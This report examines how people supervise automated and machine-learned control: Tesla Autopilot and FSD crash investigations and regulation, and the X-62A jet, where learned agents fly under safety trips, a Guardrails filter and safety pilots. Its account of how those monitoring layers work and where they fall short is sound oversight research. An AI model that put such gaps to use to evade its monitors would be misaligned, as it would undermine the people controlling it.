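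A crew may re-engage the autopilot too early because two blocked probes can give the same wrong speed. In December 2010 EASA ordered crews to wait until the speeds had been consistent with the flight for 30 seconds, because the autopilot might otherwise pitch the aircraft abruptly. An AI system that sends commands to the autopilot should wait at least as long after a sensor fault, and should resume only when the pilot asks it to. Otherwise its targets could come back as the flight director's bars did, based on whatever the aircraft was doing at that moment.

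## Tesla's driver-supervised systems

A driver who supervises a Tesla needs only an ordinary driving licence, unlike the trained professionals who flew flight 447. Yet Tesla asks its drivers for roughly the same constant monitoring and immediate override expected of a pilot at Level 2A under European guidance. Tesla's two systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), are both Level 2 on the engineering society SAE's scale, which is unrelated to EASA's levels. SAE Level 2 systems steer and control speed while a person supervises throughout. Both Tesla systems use machine learning, unlike the aircraft in the four accident histories, so they offer evidence of how ordinary people supervise learned models every day.

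### From camera images to steering

Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a chosen speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also follows a route, changes lanes, turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights. The driver still makes most of the decisions about where the car goes when using Autopilot, but with FSD mostly checks decisions the software has already made.

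The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describes FSD as relying only on cameras to detect the road ahead and project a path along it, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. In earlier versions, neural networks identified lanes, vehicles and signals, and rules written by programmers then chose the path. Version 12, released in 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of that code for city streets with a single network trained on video clips.

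Broadly, such a network learns by imitation. During training, it receives camera footage and produces a path or a control movement. The developers' software compares this output with what a human driver did and adjusts the network's internal values to reduce the difference, over millions of examples. In the car, the network calculates a new output many times a second, and the car carries it out by steering, accelerating or braking. Electrek (2026) reports Tesla's claim that it trained the system on billions of kilometres of real driving.

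As with Daedalean's networks, there is no list of rules a driver could learn to predict what the system will do. The car's screen shows the planned path, but the driver has to look away from the road to study it.

### What each control does

In the Autopilot cars that NHTSA investigated, the driver could intervene with the brake, the steering wheel or the accelerator, and each had a different effect.

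| Driver's action | Autosteer | Cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| Press the brake | Switches off | Switches off |
| Turn the wheel firmly | Switches off | Stays on |
| Press the accelerator | Stays on | Lets the car go faster and does not brake while the driver holds the pedal |

Only the brake disengages the whole system. A driver who turns the wheel takes over the steering, but the car keeps its speed. This is reasonable when the driver means to steer, but dangerous when the driver bumps the wheel without noticing. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) identifies 55 crashes in which the driver appeared to have switched off Autosteer unintentionally or unknowingly. In 43 of them, the crash came less than five seconds after the steering input. The light push that released altitude hold on Eastern flight 401 had a similar effect, but that crew had about a minute and a half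 to notice.

The accelerator is the least intuitive of the three. When the driver presses it, the car keeps steering itself but no longer slows for obstacles, even though pressing it seems like an ordinary way to go a little faster.

### The investigation of 956 crashes

NHTSA first examined Autopilot after a Model S hit a tractor-trailer crossing a highway in May 2016. It closed that investigation without identifying a defect trend. NHTSA noted that Tesla had by then introduced a "strike out" rule, which meant a driver who ignored alerts could lose Autopilot for the rest of the journey. In August 2021 the agency opened a new investigation, prompted by collisions with emergency vehicles. In June 2022 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, to explore whether Autopilot was undermining the driver's supervision.

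Early evidence came from collisions at emergency scenes. In those that had video, the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. agency upgrades Tesla Autopilot safety probe, step before possible recall*. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact, so a driver who waited for it to hand over had almost no time to react.

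NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. It set aside 377 because the data were inconclusive, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was either unrelated to the crash or not fully engaged. In 211 of the others, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. Those collisions killed 14 people. Another 145 crashes involved a loss of grip, usually on wet roads.

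For 109 of the frontal collisions, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The right-hand column below adds an illustrative calculation, which is not NHTSA's. For a stationary hazard, the time a driver can spend noticing and reacting before braking to a stop is

reaction time = *T* − *v* / (2*a*)

where *T* is how long the hazard is visible, *v* is the speed and *a* is the braking. At 70 mph (31 m/s), with hard braking of 7 m/s², braking uses up about 2.2 seconds of the available time.

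| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Time to react and still stop from 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s or more | 19 (17%) | At least 7.8 s |
| 5 to 10 s | 40 (37%) | 2.8 to 7.8 s |
| 2 to 5 s | 42 (39%) | Up to 2.8 s |
| Less than 2 s | 8 (7%) | None, though braking would soften the impact |

In more than half of these crashes, an attentive driver would therefore have had at least 2.8 seconds to react. In the 135 incidents for which NHTSA could establish how the driver responded, 82% of drivers braked less than one second before the crash or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. In a fatal crash in Virginia in July 2023 that closely resembled the one in 2016, a Model Y travelling at highway speed struck the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path.

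Like the CAAS review of failed takeovers, a collection of crashes can't show how often people intervene successfully, but it does show a pattern in the failures. These drivers had passed Tesla's own test of attention before they crashed, so the test was not measuring whether they were ready to intervene.

#### Steering that switched the system off

NHTSA compared Autopilot with rival systems and called it an industry outlier because it combined a weak method of keeping drivers engaged with permission to use the system widely. When drivers tried to adjust the car's position in the lane, Autosteer resisted and then switched off. Rival systems that the agency tested let the driver steer and then resumed lane-centring automatically. NHTSA argued that Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

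The criticism is convincing because small corrections keep drivers in practice and in contact with the car. If each correction switches the system off, drivers soon learn to leave the wheel alone. One merit of Tesla's design is that the driver and the software never steer at the same time, which avoids the kind of conflict that put flight 140's tailplane out of balance. Rival systems avoid this conflict by suspending their own steering, but they then have to show the driver clearly when it has resumed.

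#### The recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, covering every model it had built with Autopilot. It concluded that the controls might, in some circumstances, be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. A software update added more prominent alerts, extra checks when drivers used Autosteer away from motorways, and suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

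NHTSA closed EA22-002 in April 2024 after identifying at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. It simultaneously opened a recall query to examine whether the remedy worked. Cars that had received the update were still crashing, and owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, which drivers could easily reverse. Inattentive drivers are unlikely to choose stricter supervision, so making it optional weakens it for those who need it most. The agency's later investigations of FSD concern different faults and do not establish whether the update changed how Autopilot drivers behave.

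### How quickly drivers take over

Laboratory studies help show whether 2.8 seconds is enough. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from automated driving. Drivers were quicker in urgent situations and slower when they were holding a device or looking away from the road.

If the average takeover time is close to the time available, many drivers would be too late. Takeover times can vary widely. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator at motorway speed, with no emergency and no set moment to take over. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control, with a median of about 4.5 seconds if they had been watching the road and 6 if they had been reading. The lack of urgency partly explains the long times, but a system designed for the average driver would leave slower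 drivers unprotected.

Most takeover experiments also begin with an alert, but drivers supervising Autopilot or FSD often have to notice the error themselves. The measured takeover times exclude this step, which may be the slowest, and the recovery after the driver first touches the wheel or brake.

#### A month behind the wheel

Attention also changes as people get used to a system. Reagan and colleagues (2021), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, followed 20 drivers for four weeks. Half had a Volvo with lane-centring as well as adaptive cruise control. By the end of the month, these drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using the combined system as they had been at the start. Once they were used to lane-centring, they were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel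 as when driving manually. Ten drivers are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that a short demonstration may overstate how well people monitor.

An IIHS study published in 2024, in which 14 people used Autopilot for a month, helps explain the change. The drivers received almost 3,900 attention reminders in about 12,000 miles and usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. Escalated warnings fell by 64% between the first week and the last as the drivers learned how the reminders worked and how little they had to do to respond to them. They were also doing more things unrelated to driving between reminders, so the drop in warnings does not show that they were paying more attention.

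Pilots also struggle to sustain attention, as flight 1951 showed, but they have a colleague, a procedure and usually more time to react than drivers, who have only a few seconds to respond to a hazard and are often distracted by a phone.

### Steering-wheel sensors and cabin cameras

The traditional way to check a driver's attention is to measure the turning force on the steering wheel. But a driver can pass this check while reading a message, and some have fooled the sensor with a weight. The sensor can also miss hands that are on the wheel. In the IIHS study, about half of the reminders came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough to register.

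A camera facing the driver measures attention more directly than a check for hands on the wheel, because it can detect where the eyes or head are pointing. The system can then warn a driver who is looking at a phone, even with both hands on the wheel. But sunglasses or poor light may defeat the camera, and a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. Hand position still matters, because a driver who sees the danger but is holding a cup needs longer to steer.

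A wheel sensor and a camera work best together, provided that the system acts on what they detect. When the IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems in 2024, it looked at alerts and emergency procedures as well as monitoring. It rated 11 of the systems poor, including both of Tesla's. Replacing the wheel sensor with a camera provides better information about the driver's attention but less about their readiness. That may be acceptable on an empty motorway, but it is harder to justify on a city street, where a child can step out a second or two ahead of the car.

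### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

NHTSA's investigations of FSD have moved beyond drivers' attention to whether the system gives them a fair chance to intervene. In October 2024 the agency opened a preliminary evaluation of four crashes in fog, sun glare or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. It upgraded this to an engineering analysis in March 2026. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that the agency takes this step when its findings suggest that a safety problem may be real and significant.

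By then the investigation covered nine crashes and about 3.2 million cars, and AP's *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reported that it could lead to a recall. FSD has software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA found evidence that this software could miss the problem or warn too late, and that FSD sometimes lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla told the agency that updated software would have prevented three of the nine crashes.

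Daedalean's landing system had the same weakness, since its camera picked up less than the people on board could see. A driver who can see through thin fog may assume that the car can too.

NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2025 into traffic violations such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. It covers 2.88 million cars, and NHTSA was reviewing 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, a car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. When a car is still moving towards a red light, the supervising driver has to judge whether it will brake late or not at all, which is hard to tell until little time is left.

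In June 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into a Model 3 that crashed into a house and killed a resident. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that the driver told sheriff's deputies he was using an automated driving system. His statement does not establish that the system was on. Even if it was, it may not have caused the crash, because the driver could have overridden it with the accelerator.

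In 2026 NHTSA closed an inquiry into cars that braked suddenly for no visible reason, because it saw little demonstrated danger to drivers. It added that closing the inquiry did not rule out a defect.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

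Because McGee's foot was on the accelerator, the cruise control would not brake, although Autosteer was still on. Tesla argued that he had overridden the system and that his own recklessness caused the crash. McGee testified that he had trusted the car to help him if he made a mistake. The lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, monitored them poorly and encouraged them to expect too much.

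In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee. As Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports, the award against Tesla had three parts:

| Award against Tesla | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides' estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |
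| Total | $242.6 million |

The compensation is Tesla's one-third share of about $129 million. Punitive damages, which punish conduct instead of repaying a loss, make up more than four-fifths of the total. The jury therefore judged Tesla's behaviour more harshly than the 33% alone suggests. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026), and later objected that the jury had heard Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot. Those claims were relevant, though, because a driver's expectations affect how closely he watches.

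Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page (2026) listed the appeal as still pending. In July, the Chamber's coalition asked the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that product liability law should not require a carmaker to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury held the driver primarily responsible.

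Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to reverse the judgment or order a new trial. Failing that, they ask it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. If the limit were applied to Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

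General Motors had offered a system since 2017 that watched the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped highways. Better safeguards were therefore already on sale, which weakens the argument about standard features. It is still fair to ask whether a jury should hold every manufacturer to one company's best design.

### Who should bear the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples to absorb the force of a crash. The operator, who may have had only limited control, takes the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Flight 447 is one of her examples.

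In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the safety driver was looking away from the road. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had failed at her job, but Uber had designed that job, which was to watch a car that usually needed no help.

McGee's case fits less neatly because he was able to stop the car. He could have lifted his foot, pulled over or left the phone where it was. Tesla's defence has force here, because drivers who accept a warning to pay attention and then ignore it have made a choice, and a rule that excused them would leave other road users less safe.

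The driver's power to override only partly settles who is to blame, because Tesla also made choices, with more information and more time. It could restrict where Autopilot worked and decide how long a driver could look away. If many drivers fail in the same way, as in EA22-002, the manufacturer can foresee the next failure, even though each driver is still at fault for his own. A court that divides the blame can hold both responsible and give the manufacturer a reason to improve the design, without telling drivers that their attention no longer matters.

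The driver should bear the least responsibility when an attentive person could not have acted in time, the case that EASA's rule on accountability leaves open. A driver bears heavy responsibility for a crash if the hazard was visible for ten seconds, but very little if the car suddenly turned toward another vehicle and left one second to react.

### UN Regulation No. 171

Outside the United States, many countries approve cars under shared United Nations rules. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which took effect in September 2024, covers driver control assistance systems, which provide sustained steering and speed control while the driver remains responsible. Its introduction recognises that drivers may supervise a better system less, and it tells manufacturers not to use marketing terms that national authorities consider misleading.

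| Situation | What the regulation requires |
|---|---|
| The driver seems disengaged | Distinct warnings, which escalate; no new manoeuvre during a warning |
| The driver does not respond | The car comes to a safe stop |
| The system detects that it has passed its limits | It stops assisting in a controllable way and notifies the driver immediately |
| The system detects a fault affecting safety | It ends the affected assistance safely, and gradually if that is safe |
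| The driver switches the system off | No other system automatically takes over continuous steering or speed control |

The last rule addresses a version of the problem in EA22-002, where cruise control continued after Autosteer had stopped. But the rule applies when the driver switches the system off, and the regulation treats an override as a temporary intervention through the brake, accelerator, steering or transmission, so nudging the wheel may not count as switching the system off.

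Manufacturers must ensure that a driver can control the effects of the system's actions and failures, given the driver's likely reaction time. They can do this by, for example, limiting the steering or monitoring the driver. Like EASA's guidance on vetoes, the general requirement sets no fixed number of seconds. The regulation requires systems to check the driver's hands, eyes or both, but states that current technology can't directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the road.

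It also separates three ways of starting a manoeuvre such as a lane change: the driver commands it, the driver confirms a proposal from the system, or the system begins by itself after giving the driver enough notice to react. As with headings sent to an autopilot, confirmation is safer if the person is inattentive. The original text left the detailed requirements for system-initiated manoeuvres blank. Regulators have since been working on more permissive rules, and a draft amendment from April 2026 would let systems drop the hands-on request on highway-like roads at up to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

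### Approval in Europe

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD on 10 April 2026, after more than a year and a half of tests. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to retake the wheel immediately. According to RDW, sensors check the driver's eyes and whether their hands are available, and persistent inattention temporarily locks the driver out of the system. The approval relies on Regulation No. 171 and on exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which allows for new technology that existing rules don't cover.

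The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, objected within a week. Its *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) raised concerns about hands-off driving and manoeuvres that the system starts itself, and said that FSD appeared to exceed even the next planned version of the regulation. RDW answers that strict driver monitoring makes up for the wider range of tasks. That may prove right, but it depends heavily on a camera that can check where drivers are looking, not what they are thinking about.

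Speed was also disputed. Regulation No. 171 forbids a default setting that exceeds the detected speed limit by a chosen margin, although drivers can set a maximum speed themselves. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November, RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested, including a cut from 50% to 10% in how far the software could exceed the limit. On a road with a limit of 50 km/h, that lowers the highest speed from 75 km/h to 55. With braking at 7 m/s², the stopping distance after the driver reacts falls from about 31 m to 17 m, which adds more to the time budget than another warning would.

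In Europe, Tesla has renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. Twelve EU countries had allowed it by late November, most recently Italy, according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026). Approval across the EU needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The twelve countries represent 28.6%, and adding Germany and France would bring the total to only 14 countries and 62.4%. A country that allows the system at home can still vote against EU-wide approval.

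The responsible committee may vote on 15 December 2026, after postponing a meeting planned for 1 December. *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (ecomento, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that a rejection would also invalidate the national approvals. According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026), the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before an EU-wide approval.

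### Tesla's safety statistics

Tesla argues that its systems already make driving safer. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use, compared with one per roughly 1 million miles for Teslas driven without it and one per roughly 700,000 miles for all US drivers. Those figures would make Autopilot about nine times as safe as the average US driver.

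Much of the difference could come from what counts as a crash. NHTSA notes that Tesla typically counts crashes in which an airbag or a similar safety device went off, and that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. If the national figure included all police-reported crashes, the comparable distance would be

700,000 / 0.18 ≈ 3.9 million miles,

and Autopilot's advantage would shrink from nine times to about 1.6. Tesla also misses some crashes, even severe ones, because a car may have no mobile signal or may lose its antenna in the impact.

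Comparing Teslas with other Teslas avoids this problem, but people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile. Suppose that Autopilot has no effect on safety, and that drivers average one crash per 4 million miles on motorways and one per million elsewhere. If 90% of Autopilot miles but only 30% of manual miles are on motorways, Autopilot would average one crash per 3.1 million miles and manual driving one per 1.3 million, making Autopilot look more than twice as safe.

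Even a fair comparison would measure the driver and the system together. A low crash rate could mean that the software rarely makes dangerous errors, or that drivers catch many of them. The difference matters for anyone deciding whether to let drivers relax their supervision.

This dispute reached the Netherlands in June 2026, when independent researchers called the statistics Tesla had given RDW misleading marketing, as NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) reports. RDW denied that Tesla had misled it. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs of its own, and a comparison between recent Teslas in Europe without FSD and test cars there that had it. Comparing similar cars on the same continent removes some of the objections, but people driving test cars may still supervise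 more carefully than customers do after a month. RDW has softened its conclusion, from "safer than other driver assistance systems" in its first explanation to "at least as safe" in the later one.

RDW added that nearly 40,000 cars had since driven about 24 million km with FSD in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". That is encouraging but not yet much evidence. When no event has occurred in *n* kilometres, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/*n*, which here is one incident per 8 million km. At the rate Tesla claims for Autopilot in the United States, about one crash per 10 million km, the Dutch cars would have had only two or three crashes. The cars had averaged 600 km each with FSD, so most of their drivers were still new to the system.

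## The X-62A and its safety pilots

The X-62A is an experimental US Air Force jet that learned software can fly. Unlike Tesla's drivers, the people who supervise the software are among the service's most skilled instructor pilots. The software also controls the aircraft more directly than an AI that sends targets to an autopilot, because it commands pitch and roll itself.

The X-62A, also known as VISTA, is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 fighter that belongs to the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Its computers can make it handle like other aircraft, even an airliner. PBS's *AI in Military Aviation* explains that engineers removed the gun to make room for the computers. The safety pilot sits in the back, and a second person in front connects the software under test to the controls.

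### How the agents learned to fly

The software consists of agents, programs that choose actions. Developers train them in a simulator by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), which EASA's Issue 02 does not cover. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, chose dogfights as the test problem for its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme.

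The programme began in 2020 with a tournament of simulated dogfights. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes the agent that came second. It switched between several learned policies, or rules for choosing actions, each specialised for one part of a fight. The agent beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. In December 2022, developers loaded agents into the X-62A itself, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

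An agent trained with rewards learns only what its designers thought to include in them. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Ryan Hefron, DARPA's manager for ACE, said the early simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. The team added one before the live fights. Other problems appeared only in the air. *Autonomy for the World*, a case study by Shield AI, one of the companies that built the agents, says that pilots on early flights found the agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested limiting its closing speed according to range, and engineers added that constraint to the training. Shield AI, which was judging its own product, says that safety and precision improved at once.

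### From the agent's command to the control surfaces

An agent on the X-62A controls the aircraft indirectly, through a Lockheed Martin module called SACS that gives it the aircraft's current state and receives its commands. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe how their own software sent commands through the same module. The software sent a roll rate and a load factor (the lift on the wings as a multiple of the aircraft's weight, in g). SACS converted the load factor into a pitch rate, and lower layers calculated how far to move the elevators, ailerons and rudder.

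Aerospace Testing International lists SACS among the upgrades to the jet, along with Lockheed Martin's Model Following Algorithm and an updated VISTA Simulation System. In The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, a Lockheed Martin engineer says that agents send commands as if to a simulated model of the jet, and calls this setup a "sandbox". The aircraft follows these commands only while the experimental system is engaged.

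| Layer | What it does about a dangerous command | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flight rules in the agent | Should keep the agent from issuing it | They are part of the software under test |
| Simulation system | Passes it on only while engaged | A harmful command may look like a normal one |
| Safety trips | Disengage the agent at a preset limit and steady the aircraft | They cover only the limits that designers chose |
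| Safety pilot | Switches the agent off and flies the aircraft | Needs time to notice and act |

The safety trips date from the late 1990s. According to The Air Current, they monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controls, stabilises the aircraft and transfers control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, says that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve. He finds this disconcerting but trusts the system.

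Stabilising the aircraft before the pilot takes over removes much of the difficulty that earlier crews had after a disengagement. The pilots of flight 447 took over an aircraft with no reliable airspeed reading, and those of flight 140 took over one with its tailplane far out of position. A safety pilot on the X-62A should receive an aircraft that is already recovering. The pilot still has to wait for the recovery to work, which takes some experience of what a trip feels like.

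The Air Current's account of the safety trips is more convincing than The War Zone's, because Gray flew as a safety pilot in ACE and says the team deliberately left the old trips alone. The War Zone says the trips were in the agents themselves, in which case retraining an agent to change its tactics could also weaken its limits. The two accounts may describe different protections, since the agents also had their own flight rules.

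### Limits that take over gradually

A trip takes all control from the agent at once. Singletary and colleagues tested a gentler alternative called Guardrails on the X-62A in September 2024. It continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180°. The smallest margin to any limit during that predicted turn is *h*. Guardrails then mixes two commands:

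command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = *e*^(−β*h*)

The constant β sets how early the system steps in. Far from a limit, λ is almost zero and the pilot's command passes through almost unchanged. At the limit, *h* is zero, λ is 1 and the aircraft follows only the backup command. Suppose a pilot near an altitude floor commands 0.5 g and the backup manoeuvre requires 1.5 g. With λ at 0.8, the aircraft receives a command for 1.3 g, enough to start pulling out of a shallow descent.

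Guardrails completed all 14 test points in five flights while a pilot tried to exceed the limits. It kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 ft in one test and out of forbidden airspace in others. Its main faults were small. The load factor exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complex way than the modeled ones. Near the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as the pilot's push and the system's correction alternated. Giving the pilot less authority would have reduced the bobbing, but the researchers preferred to preserve that authority.

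Several limits can conflict in a single manoeuvre. A level turn at bank angle φ needs a load factor of 1/cos φ, so the 75° bank that Guardrails used in one test to stay out of forbidden airspace would need 3.9 g to hold altitude, just under the 4 g limit. If the turn had needed to be slightly tighter, the aircraft would have had to cross the boundary, lose altitude or put more than 4 g on the pilot.

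A human flew all of these tests, although the researchers also intend Guardrails to supervise AI agents. A pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits is a reasonable stand-in for a badly behaved agent, but an agent might send patterns of commands that no person would try. The mathematical guarantee also assumes a simplified aircraft with no wind. At times λ was close to 1, which left the pilot with almost no influence, so a filter like this needs an override above it. In one test the pilot ended the experiment by taking over.

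### The flights and the software changes

AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counts 12 flights by AI agents between 1 and 16 December 2022, shared between ACE and one of AFRL's own programmes. For ACE alone, the usual figure is 21 test flights up to September 2023, when an agent first fought a crewed F-16. Fortune (2024) reports about two dozen similar flights between then and May 2024. The total is uncertain because Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 flights before the dogfights, whereas the dates in The War Zone include the dogfights in the 21.

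In an Air Force account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) says the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across the 21 flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. Engineers retrained the agents on the ground, often overnight, and the agents did not learn in the air. Each safety pilot therefore supervised a fixed agent that might differ from the previous day's.

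Frequent software changes are useful in research but make it harder to pool results across flights. Even if no safety pilot intervened in any of the 21 flights, the rule applied earlier to the Dutch Teslas would give a 95% upper limit on the intervention rate of 3/21, or one flight in seven, and that assumes the same software each time. Counting individual engagements instead of flights would narrow the range, but the software would still have changed between flights.

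### What "no intervention" covers

Kohler says the test pilots never needed their safety switch in the dogfights. Hefron said the pilots never had to take control from the AI in the run-up to the fights either. A speaker in DARPA's video about the programme, quoted by The War Zone, says the agents broke none of the training rules, such as those on separation between aircraft.

These statements are encouraging, but they do not rule out automatic trips, because they cover only what the pilots did and which rules the agents kept. If a trip had disengaged the agent and steadied the jet, the safety pilot would not have needed the switch, and the agent might not have broken a training rule.

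Trips did occur in the wider test programme. In the PBS film, which follows a later flight against a simulated opponent, a controller watches an agent begin to turn and says "it tripped it off". The crew moved on to the next test. Gray describes his job as taking over whenever he needs to for safety, but doesn't say how often he has done so.

None of these accounts gives a full count of the trips and pilot disengagements, with the limit that caused each trip and the reason for each disengagement. A reader would need that to judge how much the agents depended on their supervisors. Hefron also declined to say who won the fights, because the results are classified.

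The omission matters when the X-62A is used as evidence for civil aviation, because the headline about the safety switch could be the same whether an agent reached a limit on every flight or on none. In 2024 James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, said that no civil or military route existed for certifying learned agents in flight-critical systems.

### Favourable conditions for a monitor

Safety pilots on the X-62A have advantages that few airline pilots or drivers have. Their main task is to watch the agent, and Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitor very well when monitoring is their main task. They expect the agent to fail, because the purpose of the flight is to find its failures. The crew also agrees each manoeuvre beforehand, and staff in a control room announce when to load the agent and when the test is over. Engineers there watch data that the pilots are too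 busy to follow.

The team increased the risk in stages. An agent first flew alone, then against a simulated aircraft that it could not collide with, and then with a real F-16. The flights with the F-16 began with passes to check that the agent kept its distance and stayed above the minimum altitude. Gray told The Air Current that every test point was "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary flying in an F-16.

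The safety pilot had time to react because of the altitude. Shield AI lists a minimum of 10,000 ft among the criteria for breaking off a fight. If that is height above the ground, a jet diving from it at 500 ft per second would take 20 seconds to hit the ground, which is ample time for a pilot who is already watching.

Separation from the other aircraft gave the safety pilot far less time. In the head-on passes, the jets came within 2,000 ft of each other at a closing speed of 1,200 mph. They would cover that distance in 1.1 seconds, and the 1,000 ft minimum separation in about half a second. In tests of cruising autopilots, the FAA allows three seconds after the pilot recognizes a failure, in which time these two aircraft would close by a mile. The safety pilot could call off a pass that looked wrong early on, but would hardly have had time to intervene if a problem arose at the end. The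 main protection at that point had to be the agent's own rules, the gradual build-up and the human pilot in the other jet.

The Air Force does not use EASA's levels, but the X-62A arrangement resembles the supervised control of Level 2B. Level 2A requires the pilot to cross-check every decision, which no pilot could do with the continuous stream of pitch and roll commands in a dogfight. The X-62A is good evidence that a person can stop a learned agent under favourable conditions, but much weaker evidence that a person can check its decisions one by one.

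### Do pilots trust the agents?

DARPA set up ACE partly to build pilots' trust in autonomous combat aircraft. Mark Kelly, a former head of Air Combat Command, had warned that fighter pilots would resist flying beside such aircraft unless they were completely sure the aircraft were safe. Staff at the school split trust into two questions, whether an agent can do the task and whether it does so well, safely and ethically. Shield AI's engineers asked test pilots after each flight whether they could predict and understand the agent's decisions.

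The most useful question for override is whether a pilot can predict the agent's next move, because a pilot who can will notice sooner when the agent does something else. The published answers are mostly impressions from people who worked on the programme, and they do not measure whether a pilot's trust rose and fell with the agent's reliability. A better test would record each moment when a safety pilot felt ready to intervene and compare it with what the agent was about to do.

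Public demonstrations provide little evidence about this. The Air Force Test Center's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* reports that neither Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, nor his safety pilot touched the controls during a flight in May 2024. Kendall's willingness to fly was a sign of confidence in the whole arrangement, including the pilot behind him.

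### New sensors and converted F-16s

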